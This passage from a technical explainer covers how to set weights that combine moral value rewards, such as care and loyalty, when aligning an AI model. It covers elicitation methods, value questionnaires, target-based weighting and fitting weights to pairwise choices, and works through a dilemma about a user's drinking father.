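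Worst-to-best scaling treats the gap between the worst and best options on care as equal to the gap on loyalty, before weights are applied. This can distort the choice when the options barely differ on one value. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the example of a buyer who puts 70% of the weight on price and compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretched to a scale from 0 to 10, the $200 gap outweighs everything else, and the cheapest car wins although it is the worst or joint worst on fuel economy, performance and style. A developer who rescales separately for every prompt will get the same effect whenever the responses are nearly equal on a heavily weighted value. It is safer to set the two endpoints from a broad set of prompts and use them for every prompt.

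None of these formulas uses information about what people care about. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017), a guide to asking people for scores and weights, contrasts such automatic normalisation with a *value function*, which has to come from the person's own answers. A value function's scores should reflect strength of preference, so if two responses are 0.4 apart and two others are 0.2 apart, the person should regard the first difference as twice as large.

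Morton's bisection method finds the halfway point of a scale by asking a person. For care, the developer would ask whether replacing B with the Friday deadline brings more or less than half the improvement of replacing B with A. The probabilities imply 57%, while logits and quantiles imply 50%. Someone who thinks Friday is soon enough to protect the children might say 80%. None of the formulas would then be right for this person, and the developer should adjust the care scale to fit the answer. Repeating the question within each half fills in the rest of the scale.

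### Whether people adjust weights to the range

Once the scales have endpoints, the weight on a value should depend on how far apart the endpoints are. Suppose someone is comparing jobs by salary and vacation, and each vacation day is worth about the same to them. If the difference between the most and least vacation on offer is 20 days instead of 10, going from the least to the most is worth twice as much, so the weight on vacation relative to salary should double.

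Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments to see whether it does. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes the set-up. Starting salaries ran from $25,000 to $35,000, and vacation ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. Fischer compared three ways of getting weights:

- Direct importance ratings, in which people assign weights to the attributes.
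- Swing weights, in which people judge the full step in vacation as a fraction of the full step in salary.
- Trade-off weights, in which people lower the top salary until the step in salary is worth only as much as the step in vacation.

Researchers summarise such results with an index that von Nitzsch and Weber introduced. Let m be the factor by which the ratio of the weights changes, and m* the factor by which it should change. Then

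$$\text{range sensitivity} = \frac{m - 1}{m^* - 1}$$

The index is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust correctly. Monat gives Fischer's results as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. So when the ratio should double, it rises by about 12% with direct ratings and about 62% with swing weights. Fischer also found that people gave the most important attribute more weight when answering trade-off questions than when using the other two methods.

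von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, compared a method in which people state the ratios directly with one that estimates the weights by regression. Both fell short of the required adjustment, the regression by less. According to Monat, the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34.

Studies of direct ratings don't all agree. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* found that the range affected all five measures it covered, including people's own ratings of importance. But an effect in the right direction can still be much too small, and Monat's review found no study in which people adjusted fully.

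Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) had college students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants. They concluded that people already assume a plausible range of outcomes when they judge an attribute's importance, and that they keep to that judgment when the options change. Monat adds a moral explanation, which is that changing a weight to suit the options may feel like admitting that one's values depend on the situation, and most people would resist that.

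If so, moral values should be especially hard to weight. None of these experiments used them, but Baron reports a similar study about road safety. People would pay only 20% more for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. Baron remarks that people find it surprisingly easy to say that health matters more than money without much regard for the amount of either. He notes that Keeney, who lists twelve mistakes in stating trade-offs, had earlier called insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake". Someone would make the same mistake with moral values by saying that care matters twice as much as loyalty, whether the care at stake is a child's safety or a guest's comfort.

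Some decision analysts object to asking people how important each criterion is. Morton calls such questions meaningless, because whether saving lives is more important than saving money depends on how many lives and how much money. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, say that importance weights have no mathematical definition. They also report that students who claim to understand swing weights go back to rating importance when they think they know the subject well. People asked to weight moral values may do the same, since most probably think they know their own morality well.

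### Asking about swings

The swing method asks about concrete improvements. Adapted from Morton's description, it has five steps:

1. Find the worst and best score that each value reward takes among the responses.
2. Describe a response that is at its worst on every value.
3. Ask which value the person would raise from worst to best first, which next, and so on.
4. Give the most valuable swing a score of 1, and ask what fraction of it each of the others is worth.
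5. Divide each answer by the width of the swing in reward points, then scale the results so that they sum to 1.

In the father's case, both rewards run from 0.2 to 0.9. A response that scores worst on both would advise the user to complain to the neighbours about the drinking and tell the sister nothing. The user is asked which they would improve first, care (protecting the children as well as A does) or loyalty (respecting the father's confidence as well as B does). Suppose the user picks care and thinks the swing in loyalty is worth 60% as much. Both swings are 0.7 points wide, so the weights are 1/1.6 = 0.625 for care and 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 for loyalty. A scores 0.64, C 0.60 and B 0.46, so the assistant advises telling the sister.

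Halving the loyalty scores narrows the loyalty swing to 0.35 points, but the user is still looking at the same advice with the same consequences, so the answer should still be 60%. Dividing by the new width gives weights of 0.45 for care and 0.55 for loyalty, and A wins again by the same proportion. Loyalty now has the larger weight, although its swing matters less to the user. Morton suggests speaking of the weight of a swing when presenting such results, because people object when something like safety appears to have a low weight.

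People may also object to putting numbers on moral feelings. Morton describes a method called MACBETH, which lets them use words, from "very weak" to "extreme", to rate a difference. Software then looks for numbers that fit all the answers and points out contradictions.

### Asking for a trade-off

The trade-off method replaces the question "what fraction?" with a search for two responses that the person finds equally good:

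1. Take one response that is best on care and worst on loyalty, and another that is the reverse. Here these are A and B.
2. Ask which is better. This user says A.
3. Make the preferred response gradually worse on its strong side until the person no longer prefers it.
4. Set the two weighted rewards equal and solve for the weights.

To make A worse on care alone, the developer can delay it, so that the user tells the sister after one more visit, after two more, and so on. The user breaks the promise in every version, so loyalty stays at about 0.2 while care falls. Suppose the user has no preference between B and a version with a care score of 0.55. Then

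$$0.55\,w + 0.2\,(1-w) = 0.2\,w + 0.9\,(1-w)$$

which gives 0.35w = 0.7(1 − w), so w = 0.67. The swing question gave 0.625. The gap is in the direction that Fischer found, with the trade-off putting more weight on the more important value. It makes no difference here, because A wins at any care weight above 0.57. For a user who puts the loyalty swing at 80% of the care swing, w would be 0.56 and C would win narrowly, so a discrepancy of this size could change the advice. Such a user should answer a few more questions before the developer relies on the weights.

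The answer can also depend on which side the person adjusts. Baron asked 53 people about buying a CD player or a television from shops at different distances. When they stated the most they would pay to save an hour of travel on a $90 CD player, their answers implied that an hour was worth about $16. When they stated how long they would travel to save $20 on a $110 player, the implied value was about $40 an hour. When the purchase was a $270 television instead of the $90 CD player, an hour's travel was worth about $29, so people seem to judge a saving partly as a proportion of the price. By analogy, a developer should ask some trade-off questions in which care gets worse and others in which loyalty gets worse, and compare the results.

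With three or more values, the answers can be checked against one another. If the care swing is worth twice the loyalty swing, and the loyalty swing is worth 1.5 times the honesty swing, then the care swing should be worth three times the honesty swing. People's direct answers are often inconsistent in this way. Baron suggests showing them the inconsistency and letting them resolve it. In health studies that Baron cites, people did not seriously object to this, and the results of different methods agreed more closely afterwards.

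It is also better to show people the responses than the scores. Baron reports that the range sometimes did not affect the exchange rates implied by people's ratings, as it shouldn't when a dollar or a minute has a fixed meaning. The rates were more likely to shift when the numbers had no clear meaning for the participants, as with exam grades. Almost no one has a clear sense of what a care score of 0.55 means, but people can understand an outcome such as a sister finding out after two more visits.

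All these questions concern one prompt, but the weights will apply to many. Suppose another user asks whether to tell a friend about the surprise party that others are planning for her. A loyalty classifier might well give 0.2 for spoiling the surprise, the same score as for breaking the promise to the father. The loyalty swing is 0.7 points in both cases, but much less is at stake with the party. A person answering honestly would give a different exchange rate for each prompt, because the reward function doesn't measure how serious a disloyalty is. To detect this problem, a developer can ask the swing questions on several prompts and compare the exchange rates. If the rates vary widely, the developer needs to rebuild the reward so that its points reflect the stakes. Even if the rates are stable, adding the rewards is legitimate only if the person's preferences meet further conditions.

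### How the questionnaires work

These interviews take time. Psychologists already have questionnaires that produce one number per value, so the obvious shortcut is to use those numbers as weights.

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) has 32 items. For half, the respondent rates from 0 to 5 how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to their judgments of right and wrong. For the other half, they rate their agreement with a statement, also from 0 to 5. Two items serve only to catch inattentive respondents. The other thirty cover the five foundations, and the six answers for each foundation are added to give a score between 0 and 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

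Dividing the care and loyalty averages by their sum gives weights of 0.56 and 0.44. With these weights, the assistant advises the average moderate to set the Friday deadline. If the care score were 22 instead of 20.2, it would advise telling the sister. With the halved loyalty scores, it would advise telling the sister at either care score. Respondents can't account for the halving in their answers, because no item in the questionnaire refers to a reward function.

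The loyalty score also covers more than the father's case needs. Two of its six items concern love of one's country and pride in its history, another is about being a team player, and only one asks about loyalty to family members who have done something wrong. A patriot with no strong family feeling can therefore get the same score as someone who would never betray a parent. The questionnaire also mixes two kinds of answer, ratings of relevance and ratings of agreement. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fits the questionnaire much better when it accounts for the two kinds of item separately.

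Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire is more indirect. It describes people by what is important to them, and respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, gives the example "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which measures conformity. The version in the European Social Survey has 21 portraits for ten values, and each value's score is the average of two or three answers. With so few portraits per value, the scores are noisy, with an average internal consistency of 0.57, compared with 0.77 for the same ten values in the longer revised version.

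Anyone who uses the survey's data should check whether a high score means that a value matters more or less to the person. In the coding that the German research institute GESIS documents, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all". Using these scores directly as weights would give the most weight to whatever the person cares about least.

Reversing the scale fixes that, but the position of zero is still arbitrary, and moving it changes the ratio of two ratings, which serves as the exchange rate between the two values. Suppose a questionnaire of this kind gives someone 4.5 for care and 3.5 for loyalty on a scale from 1 to 6. The care weight is 4.5/8 = 0.56, and the Friday deadline wins. If the designers had numbered the same six answers from 0 to 5, the scores would be 3.5 and 2.5, the care weight would be 3.5/6 = 0.58, and telling the sister would win.

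### Centring

Many researchers first *centre* the ratings by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) explain that researchers usually treat the average as a habit of answering, since some people agree with almost everything. Schwartz's reason for correcting it is that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and therefore on how important each value is relative to the person's others.

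Centred scores average zero, so some must be negative unless all the ratings are equal. Suppose someone gives 5 to care and fairness, 4 to sanctity, and 3 to loyalty and authority. The average is 4, so the centred scores are 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1. As weights, these would make the assistant ignore sanctity and seek out disloyalty, even though a rating of 3 means "a little like me". In the father's case, telling the sister would score well partly because it breaks the promise, and telling the neighbours too might score even better.

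Centring makes sense for comparing people. A low centred score for loyalty means the person rates it below their other values, which may predict their attitudes well. A negative weight, however, means the person would give up something good to be less loyal. The manual for the revised questionnaire, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

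Centring may also discard real information. Borg and Bardi argue that a person who gives low ratings to everything may simply be less guided by values than someone who gives high ones. If so, a person's average rating could help set the overall size of the weights, and so how far the model departs from its reference behaviour. But it can't determine how much weight each value should get relative to the others.

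### The case for using importance ratings

Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, holds that values apply across situations, and that how much a value contributes to an action depends on both its importance to the person and its relevance to the action. The questionnaires deliberately leave out the situation, so a rating measures only importance. If the ratings are used as weights in a weighted sum, the reward functions have to supply the relevance.

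Monat's defence of importance ratings relies on this division of labour. Monat suggests that people who call one thing twice as important as another have in mind a range between the best and worst outcomes they have met or can imagine. If the scores use that wide range, the ratings can serve as weights without adjustment. A small difference between the options then produces a small difference in scores. In the car example, the buyer might regard $12,000 as an excellent price and $20,000 as a terrible one. The three prices then score 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 out of 10, and the best car wins.

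For moral values, the developer would fix loyalty at 0 for the worst betrayal the person can imagine and at 1 for the greatest loyalty. Breaking a promise to protect children is far from the worst betrayal, so the choice between A and B might move loyalty only between 0.45 and 0.55. Leaving the children with a drinker is more serious, and care might move between 0.3 and 0.7. Let γᵢ be the importance rating of value i, scaled so that the ratings sum to 1, and qᵢ the share of the full range that the options cover. In the notation used here, Monat's formula for the weight of each swing is

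$$\lambda_i = \frac{\gamma_i\,q_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j\,q_j}$$

The average moderate's ratings are 0.56 for care and 0.44 for loyalty. With shares of 0.4 for care and 0.1 for loyalty, the care swing has a weight of 0.83, and the assistant advises telling the sister. For the surprise party, the ratings would stay the same, but the shares would be different, and so would the advice.

Monat tested this with 42 graduate students and staff, who used both importance ratings and swing weights to compare three cars priced within $200 of one another. The Saturn cost $100 more than the Cavalier but was at least as good on everything else. Importance ratings with wide scales put the Saturn ahead for every participant, whereas swing weights wrongly put the Cavalier ahead for 14% of them. With televisions, the error rate for swing weights was 23%. People who got the wrong order had typically given about a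 third of the total weight to a trivial difference in price. Two thirds of the participants in the car experiment preferred importance ratings, often because they found them more intuitive.

These results are encouraging for simple ratings, but Monat designed the test around the situation in which swing weights do worst, where the options are nearly equal on a heavily weighted attribute. The wide scales would have shrunk a $100 difference to almost nothing under most plausible weights. Monat also acknowledges that the ranges people supposedly have in mind are still a hypothesis. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than others, although Monat objects that they never asked people for their own extremes. Prices also have a unit, so a buyer can name an excellent price. It is much less clear that two people who imagine the worst possible betrayal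 are thinking of the same thing, or that a classifier could correctly place a broken promise on a scale that ends there.

Questionnaires are also quick, and survey data already exist for many countries. Schwartz reports that 90 per cent of respondents finish the 21-portrait version within five minutes. Often the exact weights don't matter. For example, any care weight between 0.43 and 0.57 leads to the Friday deadline. Where they do matter, a developer could give a few hundred people both the questionnaire and the swing questions, then estimate how well the ratings predict the exchange rates for a particular set of reward functions. The ratings would then be evidence about a person's weights, with a measured margin of error. The developer would have to repeat the study whenever the reward functions changed.

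## Computing the weights from the value levels a person wants

Interviews and questionnaires derive weights from how much each value matters to a person, but weights can also be derived from the result the person wants. In *MAP* (Wang, Le and colleagues, 2025), the user states a minimum average level for each value, for example 0.65 for care and 0.5 for loyalty. An algorithm then finds the weights that meet those minimums with the least change to the reference model. Since value levels don't move in proportion to weights, someone who has a particular result in mind may do better to state it directly.

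### From minimum levels to weights

Let tᵢ be the minimum level, or *target*, for value i, and Jᵢ(π) the level that a policy π reaches. The problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \ge t_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

where 𝔼ₓ is the average over prompts. Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimising under constraints, solve it in four steps:

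1. Give each value a weight wᵢ of at least zero, and subtract wᵢ(Jᵢ(π) − tᵢ) from the divergence for each value. Exceeding a target now lowers the total, and missing one raises it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and find the policy with the lowest total. The targets are constants here, so this is the same as maximising the average weighted reward minus the divergence. That is the ordinary training problem with β = 1, and its solution is

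$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x(w)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;e^{\,w^{\top} r(x,y)}$$

3. Put this policy back into the total. What remains depends only on the weights:

$$g(w) = w^{\top} t - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_x(w)\big]$$

4. Find the non-negative weights that make g as large as possible. If some policy exceeds all the targets, these weights give the solution to the original problem.

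The slope of g with respect to weight i is tᵢ − Jᵢ(π_w), the amount by which the level of value i falls short of its target. So the search raises the weight of any value below its target and lowers the weight of any value above it, though never below zero. Because g is concave, any local maximum is also a global maximum. At the end, each value is either exactly at its target or above it with a weight of zero.

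The developer doesn't have to train a model at every step. They score a sample of the reference model's responses once (Wang and colleagues use 2,000), then estimate the levels at any weights by counting each response in proportion to e^{wᵀr}. With a different β, the weights βw give the same policy. The targets therefore determine the overall size of the weights as well as their ratio, which a moral profile doesn't do.

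### The father's case with targets

Suppose A (tell the sister), B (keep the secret) and C (wait until Friday) are equally likely at the start. Care and loyalty both start at 0.57, and the user wants at least 0.65 for care and at least 0.5 for loyalty.

Only care falls short at first, so only its weight rises. At a weight of 1.06 care reaches 0.65, but the model now tells the sister so often that loyalty has dropped to 0.48. Loyalty therefore needs a weight too, and both levels will end exactly at their targets. If a, b and c are the new probabilities, then

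$$0.9a + 0.2b + 0.6c = 0.65, \qquad 0.2a + 0.9b + 0.6c = 0.5, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

The solution is a = 5/14, b = 2/14 and c = 7/14, or 36%, 14% and 50%. Since the responses started out equally likely, the log of the ratio between two new probabilities equals the difference between their weighted rewards:

$$0.7\,(w_{\text{care}} - w_{\text{loyalty}}) = \ln\tfrac{5}{2}, \qquad 0.4\,w_{\text{loyalty}} - 0.3\,w_{\text{care}} = \ln\tfrac{7}{5}$$

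This gives weights of 8.60 for care and 7.29 for loyalty. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.54 and 0.46, with β = 0.063.

Targets of 0.7 for care and 0.5 for loyalty can't both be met. With care at 0.7, loyalty can reach only 0.47, by giving A a third of the time and C otherwise. When targets are infeasible, the weights keep growing and the search never converges. Wang and colleagues offer two fixes. The first moves all the targets back towards the reference model's levels until they are feasible, which here gives 0.66 for care and 0.52 for loyalty. This serves the user poorly, because it gives more loyalty than requested when care could have reached 0.675 with loyalty at 0.5. The second takes the values in order of priority and raises each as far as possible. With care first, it reaches 0.675 for care and 0.5 for loyalty.

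The table shows how the weights respond to small changes in the targets, and to a different reference model.

| Starting probabilities (A, B, C) | Targets (care, loyalty) | Weights (care, loyalty) | New probabilities (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.65, 0.48 | 1.06, 0 | 45%, 22%, 33% |
| equal | 0.65, 0.49 | 4.23, 3.09 | 41%, 19%, 40% |
| equal | 0.65, 0.50 | 8.60, 7.29 | 36%, 14%, 50% |
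| equal | 0.67, 0.50 | 22.3, 19.1 | 27%, 3%, 70% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.65, 0.50 | 3.26, 0 | 28%, 9%, 63% |

If a user lowers the loyalty target from 0.50 to 0.48, the weights change from nearly equal to zero for loyalty. The loyalty weight is also zero with the original targets if the reference model is the one from the opening example, which already met the loyalty target. The weights therefore don't measure how much the person cares about loyalty. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, a 2025 paper on alignment with thresholds, describes them as the sensitivity of the objective to a change in each threshold. Here, that means how much further the model would have to move from the reference model if the target rose slightly. The weights depend on both the person's targets and the reference model, so a developer who switches to a new model has to compute them again.

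### Two errors in the published formulas

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for how the weights change with the targets, and its sign is wrong. When the weights change slightly, the levels change by V times that amount, where V is the covariance matrix of the value rewards, computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. For values that are exactly at their targets, it follows that

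$$\frac{dw}{dt} = V^{-1}$$

The theorem has −V⁻¹, although the proof in the paper's appendix arrives at +V⁻¹. With the minus sign, a person who asked for more care would get a lower weight on care. In the father's case with targets of 0.65 and 0.5,

$$V^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 480 & 440 \\ 440 & 420 \end{pmatrix}$$

so raising the care target by 0.001 adds about 0.48 to the weight on care and 0.44 to the weight on loyalty. The entries are this large because care and loyalty are almost exact opposites among these three responses. The same sensitivity applies to errors in the scores: Wang and colleagues' own result on robustness gives a useful guarantee only when no combination of the rewards is nearly constant.

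The second error affects the weights themselves. In the printed version of g, the average over prompts is inside the logarithm, giving log 𝔼ₓ[Zₓ(w)] instead of 𝔼ₓ[log Zₓ(w)]. Wang and colleagues prove their result without prompts and say it extends easily to them, but the extension needs a separate Zₓ for each prompt. Two related papers have the average outside the logarithm, as in the derivation above: *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026).

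The pooled formula treats the mix of prompts as something the developer can change. Suppose half the users ask about the father and half ask for a recipe, and every recipe scores 0.9 for care. Average care starts at 0.733, and the target is 0.775. Only the advice about the father can improve, so its average care has to rise from 0.57 to 0.65, which takes a weight of 1.06. The pooled formula gives a weight of 0.68 because part of the rise it calculates comes from a larger share of recipe requests. At that weight, with the mix of prompts unchanged, average care rises only to 0.761, about two thirds of the way to the target.

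Pooling can also return weights for targets that no model can meet. If every recipe scored 0.5 for care, the average could never exceed 0.7, even with the best advice about the father, but the pooled formula would still return finite weights for a target of 0.85. A developer should use the version with a separate Zₓ for each prompt, which needs several sampled responses per prompt.

### What happened in experiments

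Wang and colleagues tested their method on two language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama2-7B-chat. They set most targets as percentiles of the scores that the original model's answers received. They applied the weights in two ways. One was to generate several answers and pick one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^{wᵀr}. The other was to fine-tune the model on the weighted reward. These are the average scores for OPT-1.3B on conversational prompts:

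| Targets and method | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 |
| 70th percentile on all three, picking | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 |
| 70th percentile on all three, fine-tuning | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 |
| 80th percentile on helpfulness only, picking | 1.99 | −0.75 | −0.35 |
| 80th percentile on harmlessness only, picking | 1.97 | −1.86 | 0.97 |

Using the weights to pick among answers improved all three values at once, while aiming for only one value made the other two worse. Fine-tuning with the same weights made helpfulness much worse and cut the coherence score from 0.43 to 0.10, even though the targets also required the model to maintain coherence.

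For Llama2-7B-chat, a target of the 80th percentile on all three values passed the feasibility check. The helpfulness score was then −0.93, compared with −1.01 for the original model and −0.39 when only helpfulness had that target. The joint run almost certainly missed its target by a wide margin. The pooled formula may have allowed an unreachable target, and picking from a handful of answers also limits how far the scores can rise.

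Weights computed from targets improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more often than random weights did. When the researchers picked among answers, 55% of the computed sets of weights raised both average scores, compared with 21% of the random sets. With fine-tuning, the figures were 52% and 35%. In theory, every computed set should have raised both scores, because the targets were all above the original model's levels.

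Wang and colleagues also plotted random weights that summed to less than 6 and marked those that improved every value. The marked region was visibly narrower when humour was added to helpfulness and harmlessness, though they give no percentages. Each additional value is one more condition the weights must satisfy. The range of suitable weights can be narrow even with two values. In the father's case with equal starting probabilities, weights that sum to 6 raise both levels only if care has between 49.6% and 50.4% of the total.

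Other groups, using a single safety constraint, report results closer to their targets. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, computed the weights for eight safety margins, and trained a model for each. The safety gains were close to the predictions. Chittepu and colleagues found that their computed weight just met the limit on harm, while smaller weights exceeded it and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, however, its ratings barely changed with the weight. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. The improvement may also have been too small for an outside reader to notice.

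Training can miss a target even when the weights are right. In an earlier experiment, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, took a model that wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women, and set a target of 50%. After training, 36.7% were about women.

Harmlessness is the only clearly moral value in these experiments. Wang and colleagues' other targets covered humour, helpfulness, positive sentiment and text quality. Moral values may well be harder to target, because in a dilemma, by definition, they conflict across the available responses, and the weights are most sensitive in such cases.

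### What weighted sums can and cannot reach

Wang and colleagues claim to prove that weighted sums of the value rewards can reach the entire Pareto frontier. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, a 2025 paper on changing the weights during training, says that sums with fixed weights provably cannot reach parts of it. Both claims can be true because they concern different frontiers.

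Value levels are averages, so mixing two policies gives levels on the straight line between theirs, and the set of reachable levels is convex. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this for stochastic policies. For any point on the edge of a convex set, there are weights under which no other point scores higher. With a KL penalty, the weights have to grow without limit to approach the frontier. Without one, policies may tie. At a care weight of exactly 4/7, for example, A, C and every mixture of the two score the same, so the weights don't determine which to use.

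Dents appear in the frontier when mixing isn't allowed, and they can also appear when a network can't represent every policy. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* points to the irregular relation between a network's parameters and its results as a source of dents. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, a 2025 comparison in small simulated worlds, weighted sums with 11 settings missed solutions in the dented parts of the frontier, while an algorithm that tracks the frontier directly found most of them.

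Non-negative weights cannot always reproduce the levels of a model trained on an arbitrary reward, although Wang and colleagues also claim that they can. When the three responses start out equally likely, the level on both values is 0.57. A model that chooses A or B with equal probability has a level of 0.55 on both, and no non-negative weights can lower both levels. The proof treats the desired levels as minimums, so a reference model that already exceeds them stays unchanged.

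Someone who finds the reference model too deferential to authority and wants less deference needs a maximum or an exact target, and the weight may then be negative. Khalifa and colleagues use exact averages and allow weights of either sign. In one test they set a target of 10% for biographies about sports, and the share fell from 19.5% to 11.9%. Someone with a negative weight on authority may still value some deference, because the weight would mean only that the reference model defers more than they want.

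### A compromise that never wins

If C scores 0.5 on both values instead of 0.6, it loses to A or B at every weight, as in the opening example. Even with a KL penalty, no non-negative weights can raise C's probability above a third if the three responses start out equally likely.

Setting targets doesn't help either. The reference model averages 0.53 on both values, so if the user asks for C's own levels of 0.5 and 0.5, the weights are zero and the model stays unchanged. If the user asks for 0.55 and 0.55, the only policy that meets both targets chooses A half the time and B half the time, and never chooses C. Weights of −10 on both values would raise C's probability to 58%, but they would favour uncaring and disloyal answers even more than C.

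A person can reasonably prefer C to the coin toss. Suppose they value a response at the lower of its two scores. C is then worth 0.5, while A and B are worth 0.2 each, so the coin toss is worth 0.2 on average. If they instead averaged each score across A and B first and then took the lower average, the coin toss would be worth 0.55 and would beat C. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains that judging each outcome before averaging matters when a person's preferences involve risk or fairness. For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes. So a weighted sum of these scores can't represent the preferences of anyone who prefers C to the coin toss, even if there is no philosophical objection to adding moral reasons.

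The developer can serve this person by using the lower of the two scores as the reward instead of a weighted sum. With β = 0.1, C then gets a probability of 91%. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such non-linear rules made training worse. But it applied them to the training losses for each objective, and a rule that only scores a finished response may not have that problem.

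Khalifa and colleagues' method can set minimums for each response as well as for the average. When every response must satisfy a condition, the best policy discards those that fail and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Requiring each response to score at least 0.4 on both values would leave only C. In their experiments, training again fell short of the requirement. When every biography had to be about a scientist, 74.7% were.

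### What target levels ask of a person

To set a target of 0.65 for care, a person has to know what an average care score of 0.65 looks like. Percentiles are easier to understand, but they depend on the current model, and a response at the 80th percentile for a callous model may still be callous. Wang and colleagues also suggest asking for a relative change, such as making harmless answers 20% more likely, which they implement by adding log 1.2 to the average log-probability from a classifier. Rewards learned from pairwise comparisons have no natural zero, so their absolute levels are meaningless. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting targets as margins over the reference model.

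Example answers would probably help the person more than any of these scales. The developer already has a scored sample of responses and can draw answers from it that a model would give under several feasible sets of targets, without training anything. The person could then read a dozen answers for each set of targets and choose the set they prefer.

The person also has to care about averages. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter, who may want to balance time, cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one. A loyalty target is an average over all of a model's conversations, so the model can meet it by keeping surprise parties secret while giving away serious secrets. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in limits on average harm, which can miss rare but severe failures. Even for a single prompt, the model that meets the targets of 0.65 and 0.5 tells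 the sister 36% of the time and keeps the secret 14% of the time, but the user with the sick father asks once and gets only one answer.

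## Inferring weights from a person's judgments

A person who can't name a weight or a target level can usually still say which of two answers is better. With enough of these *pairwise comparisons*, a developer can infer the weights that best explain the person's choices. Here the person judges the answers overall, not on a single value as in the earlier comparisons, so the choices reflect how they trade the values off.

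### Fitting weights to comparisons

The method reuses the Bradley–Terry model, this time with differences in the weighted reward. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, let Δᵢ = rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y′) be the lead of y on value i. Then

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1\Delta_1 + \dots + w_N\Delta_N)}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w_1\Delta_1 + \dots + w_N\Delta_N$$

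The second form is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The coefficient for each value is its weight. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) fits the same formula to choices between two kidney patients, but replaces the value rewards with differences between the patients in features such as years of life gained.

Suppose a user answers twenty questions. In ten of them, the options have the same scores as A (tell the sister) and C (wait until Friday), so the A-like option leads by 0.3 on care and trails by 0.4 on loyalty. The user picks it six times. In the other ten, the options score like C and B (keep the secret), and the user picks the C-like option nine times. With two weights and two kinds of question, the model can match both shares exactly:

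$$0.3\,w_{\text{care}} - 0.4\,w_{\text{loyalty}} = \ln\tfrac{6}{4}, \qquad 0.4\,w_{\text{care}} - 0.3\,w_{\text{loyalty}} = \ln\tfrac{9}{1}$$

The solution is a weight of 10.8 for care and 7.1 for loyalty. With these weights, the model also predicts that the user would prefer A to B 93% of the time, although nobody asked the user to compare them. When there are more kinds of question than weights, usually no set of weights matches the answers exactly, so the software looks for the weights that make the actual answers most probable.

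The weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.60 and 0.40, so the assistant advises telling the sister. If the user had picked the A-like option five times instead of six, the care weight would be 0.57 and A and C would tie. If the user had picked it four times, a change of two answers out of twenty, the care weight would be 0.55 and the assistant would advise the Friday deadline.

### Direction and length

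Doubling both weights doubles every weighted reward, so the ranking of responses stays the same. Only the ratio of the weights, which is the direction of the weight vector, determines which response wins. The length of the vector measures how decisively a person chooses, meaning how often they are expected to pick the winner. With doubled weights, the user would pick the A-like option 69% of the time and the C-like option 99% of the time. With halved weights, they would pick them 55% and 75% of the time.

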